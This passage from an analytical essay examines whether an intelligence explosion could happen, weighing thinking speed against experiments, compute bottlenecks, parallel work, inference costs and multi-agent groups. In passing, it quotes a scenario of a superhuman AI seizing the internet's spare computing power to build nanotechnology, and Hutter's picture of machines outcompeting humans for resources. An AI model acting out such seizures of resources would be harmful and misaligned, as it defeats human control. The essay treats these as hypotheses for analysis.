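Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the series only to illustrate positive feedback, and that it "does not describe a plausible situation". Nothing guarantees that each doubling will take the same two years of work. He still made the weaker claim that once machines can affect the speed of research, the past speed of human research is no longer a guide.

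Another participant, Damien Sullivan, noted that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next, and he saw no reason why this should be explosive. But those chips only gave the engineers faster tools and did not make them think faster. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky later imagined giving the engineers at Intel, a chip maker, computers from ten years in the future, sealed so that nobody could copy them. He thought it would be very wrong to expect chips to improve ten times as fast as a result. Presumably the engineers would still need as long to think, hold meetings and build factories. Yudkowsky's series requires the engineers themselves to run on the new chips.

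Even then, they might not think twice as fast on chips that are twice as fast. Vinge suggested in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005) that software's effectiveness might rise only with the logarithm of hardware power, and offered this as one way a singularity might fail to happen. Suppose the engineers think at human speed at first, at twice human speed after one doubling of the hardware, at three times after two doublings, and so on. The rounds then last 2, 1, ⅔, ½ years and so on, a series with no finite sum, so the engineers never reach infinite speed in a finite time. Even a hundred doublings, far more than anyone can expect from chips, would make them only 101 times as fast as people.

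The kind of hardware progress matters too. Leitl (1996), in the earlier mailing-list thread, objected that chips were already close to saturation and that memory speed was hardly rising. He was wrong about saturation, because transistor counts kept doubling for decades. But clock speeds have risen little since the mid-2000s, and most of the gain since then has come from processors working in parallel. Such progress makes it easier to run more minds than faster ones.

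Chips also have to be made, and an engineer's thinking speed has no direct effect on how long that takes. If each generation spends three months in a factory, n doublings take 4(1 − 2^−n) + n/4 years. Twenty doublings, or about a million-fold gain, then take nine years instead of four, and after the first few rounds growth is roughly exponential, doubling about every three months. This illustrates the rule in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that blow-up is impossible unless the length of the rounds shrinks towards zero. A million-fold gain in nine years would still be extraordinary, but with a factory delay of a year it would take 24.

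### A fast society, from inside and outside

Marcus Hutter, who works on mathematical definitions of intelligence, examines the difference between speed and intelligence in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). He imagines a society of minds living in a simulated world inside computers. If engineers speed up the minds and their simulated world by the same factor, the inhabitants still have the same conversations and make the same discoveries in the same order. At a million times the original speed, a century of their history takes 53 minutes of ours. They could notice the change only by observing the outside world, which would seem to have slowed down.

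Outsiders would see something very different. In passages that Hanson quotes in *Hutter on Singularity*, Hutter predicts that the insiders' affairs would soon move too fast for outsiders to understand, and that after a brief period the two groups could no longer interact intelligently. Vinge had similarly said in the 1998 debate that merely running uploads, or emulated human minds, faster would not make them much greater "within themselves", though they would look superhuman from outside.

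Hanson replied that foragers had been in the same position towards farming societies, and farmers towards industrial cities. The newer societies changed faster, and outsiders found them harder to follow as the change sped up. His examples suggest that outsiders lose contact gradually, but none of those societies lived even ten times as fast as its neighbours.

Hutter also describes an outward explosion, in which computers don't get any faster but more and more matter goes into building them. Outsiders might keep up with each machine, but they would have to compete with a growing population of machines for resources, and Hutter expects them to lose.

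Whether speed counts as intelligence depends on the task. If a mind gets faster and its surroundings don't, it can think for longer before each move. A chess player with a hundred times as long per move would play better, so speed and intelligence are hard to separate on a timed test. In noughts and crosses, extra time doesn't help a competent player, who already makes the best move. Extra thinking time will often help a fast scientist, as it does the chess player, but the scientist must still wait for the natural processes being studied.

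### Kelly's "Thinkism"

Kevin Kelly made this the centre of his case against a singularity in *Thinkism*, his word for the belief that thinking alone can solve problems. He quotes a scenario in which a superhuman AI takes over the internet's spare computing power, within hours works out how to design proteins, orders some by email and has working nanotechnology two days later. Kelly objects that nobody, however clever, could learn how cells age just by reading all the existing papers and thinking about them. Researchers have to experiment on living things, which takes days, months or years, and a cell's metabolism can't be hurried. He says physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

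The last claim is too strong. In 1915 Albert Einstein explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had measured more than fifty years earlier, so better thinking can get new knowledge out of old data. Protein folding, one of the steps in the scenario Kelly mocks, supports both sides. In 2020 DeepMind's program AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratories could measure them, and in far less time. But DeepMind had trained it on well over 100,000 structures that experimenters had worked out over several decades.

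Kelly does not deny that AI would speed up science, and we can calculate by how much under simple assumptions. Let w be the share of a project spent on waiting that nobody can shorten, and let s be the speed of thought compared with a human's. A project that used to take one unit of time now takes w + (1 − w)/s, a formula known in computer science as Amdahl's law. If w is 30%, thinking ten times as fast makes the project 2.7 times as fast, and thinking fifty times as fast makes it 3.2 times as fast. Even infinitely fast thought makes it only about 3.3 times as fast (1/0.3), so going from fifty times human speed to a million times speeds the project up very little.

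A speed explosion therefore depends on how much waiting its feedback loop involves. Kelly's main examples, ageing and particle physics, are among the fields where fast minds help least, and a singularity in Kurzweil's sense would presumably need progress in medicine as well as in computing. Fast minds help more in AI software research, where experiments are computations that finish sooner on more or better hardware, so fast researchers wait mainly for computing power.

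### Can thought replace computing power?

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to describe how well one input can replace another. It measures how much a firm changes its mix of inputs when their relative price changes. Suppose a laboratory uses 100 chips per researcher, and the price of chips then halves relative to researchers' wages. If σ is 2, the cheapest way to do the same research uses 400 chips per researcher. If σ is 1, it uses 200, and if σ is 0.5, it uses about 141. If σ is 0, it still uses 100, because each researcher needs 100 chips and has no use for more.

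The same number determines what happens if thinking becomes abundant while computing power stays fixed. The table uses the standard formula with a weight of 0.3 on computing and 0.7 on labour. Each entry is research output compared with today's.

| Research labour compared with today | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.7 | 5.0 | 6.3 |
| 100 times | 3.3 | 25 | 53 |
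| 10,000 times | 3.3 | 631 | 4,942 |

The column for σ = 0.5 follows the same formula as the project with 30% waiting, so it has the same ceiling. There is a ceiling whenever σ is below 1, but none when σ is 1 or above.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ for AI research. Using 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, they compared the price of labour relative to computing with the amount of computing per employee. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. This comparison gives a σ of 2.58, which implies that labour and computing replace each other easily.

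Their second model assumes that researchers learn mainly from experiments close to the size of the largest current models. Those models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive even as computing got cheaper. With this model, they estimated σ at −0.10. σ can't be negative in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

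The two results lead to different conditions for an explosion in software alone. If σ is above 1, Whitfill and Wu's condition is the one from the growth models, that λ must be greater than β. If σ is below 1, β would have to be negative, so that each advance made the next one easier. Human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

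Their data can't settle which model is right. They had one report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to all four companies in every year. The second model depends on how the number of large experiments changed, and this assumption nearly fixes that change in advance. The first model's result is fragile too. When they calculated the price of computing another way, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just inside the range where a ceiling exists. Whitfill also accepts that σ may change over time, in which case software progress might accelerate sharply for a while and then slow down. Researchers at Epoch AI, quoted in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, say that inputs elsewhere in the economy often limit each other, which is some reason to expect a low σ.

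### The slow corporation

Greenblatt and Lifland (2025), in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, offer another way to estimate what fast researchers could do with limited computing power. They imagine three companies with the same total computing power. NormalCorp resembles a future leading AI company and has 4,000 researchers and engineers working for one year. SlowCorp has 800 people, none better than the median at such a company, and only one week. AutomatedCorp has 200,000 world-class researchers and 50 years. It represents a company whose AI researchers think and work 50 times as fast as people, so they do 50 years of work in one.

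Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's progress. He argues that if losing so much labour slows progress at least tenfold, gaining a similar amount should speed it up at least tenfold, and his best guess is about twentyfold. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would make far less progress than NormalCorp, but AutomatedCorp hardly any more, has to explain why today's companies happen to have just the amount of labour beyond which more stops being useful.

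The waiting formula gives such an explanation. Suppose a company spends 30% of its time waiting for computing, and only its staff's thinking speed changes. If they thought fifty times more slowly, projects would take 0.3 + 0.7 × 50, or about 35, times as long. If they thought fifty times faster, projects would go only 3.2 times as fast, because faster thinking doesn't shorten the wait for computing, whereas slower thinking can lengthen a project without limit. So a person can consistently believe that SlowCorp would be crippled and AutomatedCorp would be only modestly faster.

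Greenblatt and Lifland illustrate this kind of objection with a farm that needs land and water to grow wheat. Cutting the water to a hundredth would destroy most of the crop, but having a hundred times as much would add little. They doubt that the objection matters much for AI, partly because the computing power available for research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without any one input becoming useless. They also imagine aliens who think fifty times more slowly than we do, and who could wrongly conclude by the same reasoning that minds at our speed would gain them little.

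The aliens could find out, though. If a human company waits 30% of the time, an alien company doing the same work would wait less than 1% of the time, and its owners would have good reason to expect a large gain from faster staff. So the dispute depends partly on how much time companies spend waiting, which they can measure. The measurement can mislead if staff can replace some of the waiting with thought. In the formula with σ = 1, for example, dividing labour by 50 makes research 15 times slower, and multiplying it by 50 makes research 15 times faster. Greenblatt's symmetry therefore holds if computing and labour replace each other about as well as σ = 1 implies, but Whitfill and Wu could not establish that they do.

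His guess of twentyfold also isn't an estimate for speed alone, because AutomatedCorp has far more researchers and better ones. The fiftyfold gain in speed includes a factor of three for working around the clock, and a further gain because the AI researchers coordinate better and can hand simple tasks to weaker, faster models. Even with all these advantages, he expects progress to speed up less than half as much as the researchers do.

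### How to wait less

Fast minds could spend less time waiting for experiments by thinking more before each one. At fifty times human speed, a week of planning takes less than three and a half hours. Suppose that a human team spends 70 days thinking and 30 days running thirty one-day experiments. Infinitely fast thought cuts the project from 100 days to 30. If careful planning shows that only ten of the experiments are needed, the project takes ten days. If eight of those ten can run at a tenth of the size, and in a tenth of the time, it takes 2.8 days, about 36 times as fast as the human team. The 30% of the time originally spent on experiments depended on how slow thinkers organised the work, and faster thinkers would organise it differently.

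AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* suggested that abundant AI labour could make experiments more efficient by removing subtle bugs, watching every run constantly and stopping runs early if they looked uninformative. It could also focus on improvements that need no large experiments, such as the software that surrounds a finished model. Some interviewees thought better experiments would make only a small difference. The interviewees' guesses for the overall speed-up ranged from 2 to 20 times, and they stressed how uncertain they were.

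Small experiments help only if their results carry over to large systems. In comments on the slow-corporation post, one participant guessed that improvements developed on rats' brains would have carried over fairly well to humans', at least for a while. The opposing view is that, below some size, researchers learn a tenth as much from an experiment a tenth as large, so shrinking it gains them nothing. Whitfill and Wu add that even if results carry over from models a thousandth of the size, so that a laboratory can run a thousand experiments with the resources of one, the gain happens only once. It raises the limit on progress but doesn't remove it, unless AI researchers keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

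Simulation could replace some physical experiments too. Hal Finney argued in the 1998 debate that computers can simulate things faster than a person can imagine them, on a larger scale and in more detail. Kelly answers that researchers must still test a simulation against the real thing, at the speed of the real thing. But they needn't test every result. A laboratory that can test one design a week would need 19 years to test a thousand, but only ten weeks if it simulated them all overnight and tested the best ten. This works if the simulation is right about whatever makes a design succeed, which is hardest to know in poorly understood fields such as ageing.

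The time it takes to train new AI systems is harder to avoid. Each new generation may spend months in training, which Forethought treats as a separate obstacle from the shortage of computing for experiments. If training takes three months, even infinitely fast researchers get at most four new generations a year. They could shorten the training runs, but would then have to improve the software enough to make up for the lost training.

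### Limits on speed alone

Most of these waits would hold back a large number of human-speed machines as much as they would fast minds. A month-long experiment would delay both equally. Both would also draw on the same fixed supply of computing power, and chips running researchers, whether a few fast minds or many slow ones, are unavailable for experiments. Both would also have to wait for society to take up inventions. Finney expected ideas to leave laboratories far faster than people could absorb them, and Hanson replied that this had long been the case.

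Suppose again that each project needs 70 days of human-speed thought and 30 days of experiments that nobody can shorten. One mind at 100 times human speed finishes a project in 30.7 days but thinks for only 0.7 of them, so it must run about 44 projects at once to keep busy. It then finishes about 520 projects per year. A hundred human-speed minds that also work on other projects while they wait finish the same number, but each project takes them at least 100 days. The waiting cuts the fast mind's lead on a single project from 100 times to 3.3 times. If there is only one project and the hundred slow minds can divide the thinking perfectly, they also finish it in 30.7 days. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* considers the case in which research can absorb only so many workers at once. Faster workers are one way to get around that limit.

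Running minds faster has some drawbacks that running more of them doesn't. A fast mind with nothing else to work on during an experiment wastes its expensive hardware. It also couldn't spread its thinking across distant data centres without long pauses, because light travels only 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, which feels like 17 minutes at a million times human speed. A question sent at the speed of light from one such mind in London to another in New York would take more than five hours of their own time to arrive, a delay that minds at human speed would barely notice.

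## Work that can be shared out and work that must be done in order

The hundred slow minds in the last comparison could match the fast one on a single project only if 70 days of thinking could be perfectly divided among them. Most projects can't be divided that way, because some steps need the results of earlier ones. Computer scientists have worked on the same problem since the 1960s, when they began to ask whether many cheap processors could replace one fast one, and much of what they found applies to minds too.

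### A fixed job and a growing one

Amdahl's law, which limits how much fast thinking helps a project that involves waiting, was originally about adding workers. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, argued in 1967 that more processors would bring disappointing gains. Let p be the share of a job that workers can divide among themselves, so that one worker must do the remaining 1 − p alone. N workers then finish the job

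1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

times as fast as one. If 5% of the job is indivisible, no number of workers can make it more than 20 times as fast, as the blog post *Why Adding More AI Agents Makes Your Team Slower* points out. If p is 0.9, a thousand workers are 9.9 times as fast as one. A single worker who thinks ten times as fast already beats them, because faster thinking also shortens the tenth of the job that nobody can share.

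Speed loses part of this advantage when a project also involves waiting. Suppose a project is 10% waiting, 20% thinking that one mind must do in order and 70% thinking that many minds can share. A hundred minds at human speed finish it 3.3 times as fast as one such mind, while one mind at 100 times human speed finishes it 9.2 times as fast. Moderate increases in both number and speed give most of that benefit, since ten minds at ten times human speed finish the project 7.9 times as fast.

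John Gustafson, who worked on parallel computers at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, replied to Amdahl in 1988. He observed that people who get a bigger computer seldom run the old problem on it. They run a larger one, such as a weather forecast on a finer grid, and most of the added work is divisible. If N workers spend a share p of their time on divisible work, they get through

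(1 − p) + pN

times as much as one worker would in the same time. With p = 0.9 and a thousand workers, that is 900 times as much. Gustafson's group had made three scientific programs run more than 1,000 times as fast on 1,024 processors, by this measure.

The two formulas are consistent. Amdahl calculated how much sooner a given job would end, and Gustafson calculated how much larger a job could be done in a given time. Science as a whole looks more like Gustafson's case, because there are always new questions for extra researchers to take up. A laboratory with ten thousand chemical compounds to test can use nearly ten thousand testers. But a feedback loop also has to finish particular jobs, since the researchers in the next round run on the chips or software that this round produces. Amdahl's formula is therefore the right one for the length of a round. More workers can make each round achieve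 more, but they can't make it shorter than the part of the work that can't be divided.

### The longest chain of steps

A single number p is a crude description of a project. A better one uses two quantities: the total work W, which is the time one worker would need for everything, and the length D of the longest chain of steps in which each needs the result of the one before. N workers can't finish sooner than W/N or sooner than D. If they never sit idle while a step is ready, and lose no time in talking to one another, they need at most

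D + (W − D)/N.

Suppose a project takes 10,000 hours of work at human speed, and its longest chain of steps that must be done in order takes 500 of them. One mind at ten times human speed would finish in 1,000 hours, and 19 human-speed minds are enough to match it. A mind at 100 times human speed would finish in 100 hours, which no number of human-speed minds can match because the chain alone takes them 500 hours. Adding human-speed minds can match a faster mind only up to a speedup of the total work divided by the longest chain, which is 20 here.

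Some tasks that seem to require many steps in order can be done in far fewer. One worker adding up a million numbers needs about a million steps, since each running total depends on the one before. But half a million workers can each add two of the numbers, half as many can add those results in pairs, and so on, and the sum is ready after 20 rounds. Nobody has found a similar rearrangement for working out the output of an arbitrary circuit of logic gates, where the signal from each gate depends on the gates before it. Computer scientists call this problem P-complete. One processor can solve it in a reasonable time, and a way for a reasonable number of processors to solve it in drastically fewer rounds would provide a way to do the same for every problem that one processor can solve in a reasonable time. Most computer scientists believe there is no such way, though nobody has proved it.

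The theory concerns the hardest cases of precisely stated problems, so it doesn't apply directly to research. Many workers can evaluate a wide, shallow circuit quickly, and a research project may likewise have many parts that can be done at once and few steps that must be done in order. But most computer scientists think no general method can turn a long chain of steps into work that many can share. If they are right, people have to find the shortcuts one at a time.

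A large workforce could also start on later steps early by preparing for every possible result of the earlier ones. If each step has two possible results, there are 1,024 cases to prepare for ten steps ahead and about a million twenty steps ahead. With ten possible results per step, a million teams can cover only six steps. Doubling the workforce therefore adds at most one step. Researchers also can seldom list the possible results in advance.

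This is a difficulty for Solomonoff's loop of human-speed machines, in which the price of computing eventually has to halve every fifteen days, or 360 hours. If any halving then needs a chain of reasoning that takes longer than that, the loop falls behind schedule no matter how many machines are working. A singularity in the mathematical sense requires ever shorter rounds, which adding copies can't provide unless the chains also keep getting shorter. It therefore probably needs minds that get faster, though a very large acceleration may not.

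### Late projects and duplicated ideas

Even when work can be divided, dividing it creates extra work. Fred Brooks, who had managed development of an IBM operating system, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. New staff have to learn the project, experienced staff have to stop and teach them, somebody has to divide the work again, and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed.

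Suppose five programmers have two months of work left, or ten person-months, and their manager adds five more. If training the newcomers takes up everyone's first month, the ten do the whole job in the second month and finish when the original five would have. Any time they spend redividing the work makes them late. If the original five had four months of work left, the ten would finish in three. Brooks's law therefore applies to projects near their end and doesn't imply that large teams are useless.

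Copies of a machine that already knows the project don't need the month of teaching, but somebody still has to divide the work. According to *Agents running in parallel get there faster*, managers find it hard to split a complex task among human engineers, especially very many of them, and it is also hard to split one among AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision).

Researchers also duplicate one another's work. Suppose that a field has 1,000 promising ideas and that each researcher picks one at random. A hundred researchers will try about 95 different ideas, and ten thousand will try practically all 1,000, so a hundred times as many people try only 10.5 times as many ideas. A shared list would prevent this duplication among the first thousand researchers, and machines could keep such a list more easily than rival laboratories can. But identical copies don't pick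 at random, and without a list or some source of variety, ten thousand of them might all start with the same idea.

### How economists estimate λ

The growth models represent these losses with the parallel exponent λ. The economist Charles Jones introduced it into models of research in 1995 to account for researchers duplicating one another's work. In the example of random picks, a hundredfold increase in researchers multiplies the number of ideas tried by about 100^0.51, so λ is about 0.51 over that range.

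Estimating λ for real research is difficult because, when research effort and technology both grow steadily, their growth rates give only the ratio λ/β. A ratio of 5, as for computer chips, fits λ = 1 and β = 0.2 just as well as λ = 0.5 and β = 0.1. To separate the two, economists need cases in which effort differs but technology is roughly the same. They often compare companies' research spending with how many patents the companies get. If companies that spend ten times as much get four times as many patents, λ is about 0.6.

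Samuel Kortum reported in 1993 that estimates of this kind ran from about 0.1 to 0.6, which means that doubling research spending would bring between 7% and 52% more patents. Patents are a poor measure of progress, because one may be worth a thousand others. MacAskill and Moorhouse use 0.75, which is above Kortum's range and is better treated as a conventional value than as a measurement.

It is also unclear whether estimates of λ based on human researchers apply to machines. When companies hire quickly, they pay higher wages and take on less able staff, so their spending rises faster than their useful labour. This makes λ look smaller than it would be for copies of one good researcher. But the estimates could also be too high for machines, because copies think alike and comparisons between companies can leave out the effort wasted when two of them race for the same invention.

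The formula N^λ is itself an assumption, and unlike Amdahl's formula it puts no ceiling on output. With p = 0.9 and λ = 0.5, a hundred workers produce 9.2 times the output of one under Amdahl's formula and 10 times under N^λ. For ten thousand workers the figures are 10 and 100, and for a million they are 10 and 1,000. Data from human teams that grew tenfold or a hundredfold could fit either curve, so they are weak evidence about a million copies. The futurist Ramez Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that the measured gains from agents working in parallel on harder problems are far smaller than those assumed in models of an intelligence explosion, and may level off.

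### A hundred copies or a hundredfold speed

If research consists only of thinking, running every researcher s times as fast multiplies the rate of research by s, as in Hutter's society of sped-up minds. Having N times as many researchers multiplies the rate by only N^λ. If λ = 0.5, a hundredfold increase in thinking produces 10 times as much research when it comes from adding copies, and 100 times as much when it comes from speeding up the researchers and nothing else holds them up.

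| λ | Gain in research from 100 times as many researchers | Increase in numbers needed to match a hundredfold speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.2 times | 100 million times |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 10,000 times |
| 0.75 | 32 times | 464 times |
| 1 | 100 times | 100 times |

Using better software to run more copies, rather than to run each copy faster, can decide whether a loop accelerates. For an AI workforce on fixed hardware, blow-up requires λ to exceed β if the improvement goes into more copies, but only requires β to be below 1 if it all goes into speed. With λ = 0.5 and λ/β = 0.7, β is about 0.71. The loop would then slow down if the improvement went into copies, but if it went into speed, the loop would accelerate until waiting or some physical limit stopped it.

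The comparison also assumes that a mind can make good use of a hundred times as much thought, which today's AI agents often can't. Toby Ord (2025), in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, examined data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete by how long those tasks take people. In the data, each agent's performance levels off as it spends more on computing. By Ord's reading, OpenAI's GPT-5 cost about $13 per hour of human work on 45-minute tasks and $120 per hour on two-hour tasks, or roughly $10 and $240 per task. The longer task therefore cost about 25 times as much, though it was less than three times as long. Ord warns that the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates and may be several times too high, but an error that affected both figures equally would not change the ratio. Running an agent faster would bring it to the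 same plateau sooner, so a mind gets the full benefit of extra speed only if it can keep making progress by thinking longer.

### What it costs to run a model faster

Speeding up a language model also costs more than running more copies of it. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. To produce a token, the chips must read the model's parameters (the numbers set by training) from memory and do arithmetic with them. One reading can serve many conversations at once, which keeps the cost down. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) calculates how much a company can speed up a model by spreading it over more chips.

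Each chip then has less to read. But a model consists of layers that work in order, and the chips must exchange results several times within each layer before they can go on. In Erdil's simplest model with several chips, an exchange takes longer as the group grows, in proportion to √n − 1 for n chips. Take Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers, on Nvidia's H100 chips. A single chip would need about 42 milliseconds to read all the parameters, and there are four exchanges per layer, or 320 per token. If messages between neighbouring chips take a millionth of a second,

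time per token = 0.64 × (√n − 1) + 42/n milliseconds.

The table applies this formula, starting from two chips because one can't hold the model.

| Chips per group | Tokens per second in each conversation | Cost per token, compared with two chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47 | 1 |
| 8 | 156 | 1.2 |
| 26 | 236 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 162 | 15 |

Going from two chips to eight makes the model 3.3 times as fast and adds only about a fifth to the cost of each token. The fastest arrangement uses about 26 chips; beyond that, extra chips add more time in exchanges than they save on reading. (Very large groups would use a better network layout, so the last row is too pessimistic.) Erdil proves that, under this formula, the fastest arrangement costs about three times the minimum per token when it uses many chips. The formula is rough, but in 2024 the fastest company serving this model on Nvidia chips reached about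 150 tokens per second, within a factor of two of the predicted maximum.

Adding chips of this kind can therefore make this model at most five times faster than the two-chip arrangement, so no budget could make it a hundred times faster this way. Larger gains need different chips, a smaller model or a design with a shorter chain. Erdil mentions a design in which two parts of each layer work at the same time instead of in turn, which can cut the exchanges per layer from four to two. By the same formula, that would raise the top speed from 236 to about 364 tokens per second. These figures are writing speeds, and how fast a model does a job also depends on how many tokens it needs.

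An owner who quadruples the number of chips can either run the same number of minds 3.3 times as fast, by using groups of eight chips instead of groups of two, or run four times as many minds at the old speed. The extra copies get more done only if λ is above about 0.86. Going from groups of eight to groups of 26 takes 3.25 times as many chips and makes the minds only 1.5 times as fast, so here extra copies get more done if λ is above about 0.35. If λ is between these two values, a sensible owner would speed the minds up somewhat and then use the remaining chips for copies.

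Even then, the owner would have reason to run hundreds of fast minds at once rather than one. On these figures, each time hardware of this kind reads the parameters, it can serve about 300 conversations before the arithmetic takes longer than the reading. Running only one conversation would make each token about 300 times as expensive and no faster.

### Elapsed time and total computation in groups of agents

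Splitting a task among agents is another way to use more computing power to finish sooner. Genewein and colleagues cite several recent studies of this trade-off, including Ord's essay *Swarm scaling* (2026), and note that the time saved for a given amount of extra computing depends on how well the task divides and how the group is organised. Claude Research, a tool from the AI company Anthropic, uses 3.75 times as many tokens with several agents as with one, according to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together*. If ten agents shared that total evenly, they would finish 2.7 times as fast as the single agent. On Erdil's figures, moving one agent from two chips to eight saves more time at far less extra cost. This comparison slightly understates the benefit of using several agents, because some of their extra tokens go into work that wouldn't fit into one agent's memory.

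That memory, the context window, limits how long a single line of thought can get. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol can hold a million tokens, and past that point it has to replace its earlier thoughts with a summary. In a forum comment on whether to let one agent think longer or to add agents, Ord guesses that thinking past the limit brings smaller gains, so that a swarm "may become competitive". His wording suggests that below the limit one long chain of thought usually makes better use of the tokens. But ten agents with 900,000 tokens each can't read one another's thoughts in full either. They have to exchange summaries, which may lose about as much as one agent loses by summarising itself. The group's clear advantage is time. At 236 tokens per second, one agent needs 10.6 hours to write nine million tokens, and ten agents need just over an hour.

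Adding agents doesn't always let work be done in parallel. In *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026), agents bid for the right to take the next step. The highest bidder acts, pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, and collects any reward from the task. Agents that run out of money are removed, and rich ones produce altered copies. All the agents in a group run on the same language model and differ only in their instructions, bids and wealth. Because only one agent acts at a time, a larger group doesn't shorten the chain of steps. Any gain comes from a better choice of which agent takes each step.

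The groups did somewhat better than a single agent on questions about company finances. They averaged 52.5% correct, against 45% for a single agent with access to every tool, although most members of the group could use only one tool each. Without the auction, the average fell to 48%. In mathematics, the average run scored 44%, below the 52% for a single agent free to attempt the whole problem. The 57% that Qi and colleagues report for a group comes from the best run. Agents also had to write a program that moves data between computers at the lowest cost. The evolving groups reached an average cost of 673, while a set of agents that made many attempts, with no selection among them, got no lower than 999.

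## Linked systems: when a group can do more than its members

In the growth models, a hundred researchers get at most a hundred times as much done as one, because λ is at most 1. Solomonoff suspected that a well-connected machine could exceed that limit. In an afterthought to his 1985 article, he wrote that it is better to have "two experts in the same head" than two in the same room, and guessed that a machine with n times the capacity would be much more than n times as productive. If he was right, linking machines of ordinary ability might produce some of the gains that other authors attribute to better minds.

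### Two experts in one head

His reason was that people can convey only part of their thinking in speech. Two scientists who work separately produce about twice as much as one, and he thought they would produce far more if they communicated very well. But they communicate mostly in words, so neither has much access to the other's wordless concepts. The parts of a large machine could exchange everything they hold, quickly and in full detail.

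Solomonoff also roughly estimated the size of the effect. He had assumed that matching the world's computer scientists would take the capacity of 10,000 human-level machines, but he came to think this was too high by a factor of at least three to ten. If the factor is ten, a machine with 1,000 times one person's capacity does the work of 10,000 people, so 1,000^λ = 10,000 and λ is about 1.33. If the factor is three, λ is about 1.14. On a fixed budget, blow-up requires λ to be greater than β, so it could still happen with β slightly above 1. He offered no measurements to support these figures. He also thought he had underestimated the price of human-level hardware by a factor of three to ten, so the two corrections partly cancel in his forecast.

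Researchers can test this idea with today's language models. As a model processes text, it stores numbers for each token in a key-value cache, which it uses to generate later tokens. For Llama 3 70B, the cache takes up about 2.6 million bits per token, while identifying the token itself among the roughly 128,000 in the model's vocabulary takes 17. Sending the cache to another model therefore takes roughly 150,000 times as many bits as sending the text.

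If the two models are identical, most of those bits add nothing, because the receiver could compute the same cache by reading the same text. Sharing caches then saves time but conveys no new ideas. Sharing could convey more if the models differ, or if the sender would otherwise have sent only a summary.

Experiments so far have found modest gains. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) trained a connection that translates one model's cache into a form another model can use. In one set of tests, it gave more accurate answers than text messages for all six pairs of models on all three benchmarks, and used less computation by the paper's estimate. In another set, it beat both text and an earlier cache-sharing method in 33 of 36 combinations. Khare's *Think Before You Speak* (2026) blended the two models' caches without any training. Accuracy rose by up to 8.6 percentage points over a single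 model, and the receiver began its answer up to 12.2 times sooner than with text.

These gains are far from the more-than-proportional increase Solomonoff expected, although he was thinking of much closer integration than a link between two finished models. It is also uncertain how much the receiver uses what it receives. *Draft-KV* (2026) examines whether the receiver's accuracy depends on which cache arrives. If a model did just as well with the cache from an unrelated problem, something other than communication would explain the improvement.

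### What it would mean for a network to wake up

In one of Vinge's four routes to a singularity, large computer networks and their users "wake up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity. He also suggested designing office networks to make a team more effective than its members, and treating the team's activity as that of a "combination organism". He thought progress was fastest on the internet, which he saw as a tool combining machines with millions of human minds. He thought amplifying human intelligence was probably an easier way to reach superhumanity than building AI from nothing, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems.

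"Wake up" suggests consciousness, which nobody knows how to detect in a network. A claim about ability is easier to test. *Superminds Test* (2026) proposes that a society of agents has collective intelligence if

g(x) > max f_i(x),

where f_i(x) is how well member i does on task x alone and g(x) is how well the group does. This is a low bar for work that people can share. Ten people who each pack boxes for an hour will beat the best packer's hour, but nobody would call them a superior mind. A fairer test would give the best member as much time or computing power as the whole group. For Vinge's purposes, the group must also beat the best humans.

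A second test is whether the group behaves as one agent. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) counts a group as an agent if we can predict what it does by treating its joint actions as the rational pursuit of a goal. The paper's simplest example is a learning program with two parts, a critic and an actor. The critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses the action the critic rates highest. The pair behaves as if it were pursuing reward, although neither part aims at the reward itself.

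The test needs a safeguard, because we can describe anything as an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour changes with its circumstances. To apply the test to the internet, we would have to identify a goal that the whole network pursues and check whether knowing that goal helps us predict anything. No obvious candidate comes to mind. A company fits the test better, since people often predict its behaviour by assuming that it wants profit.

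Moltbook is a large social network whose users are AI agents. When *Superminds Test* posed problems there, the agents answered 0.19% correctly as individuals and 0.14% jointly, about a hundredth of what a single leading model achieved by itself. This was mainly because 98.4% of posts received no comments, so the result reflects the agents' habits more than what they could do if somebody organised them. Another study of the network, *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), found that agents hardly adapted to feedback or to one another, and that none gained lasting influence.

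### The argument from history

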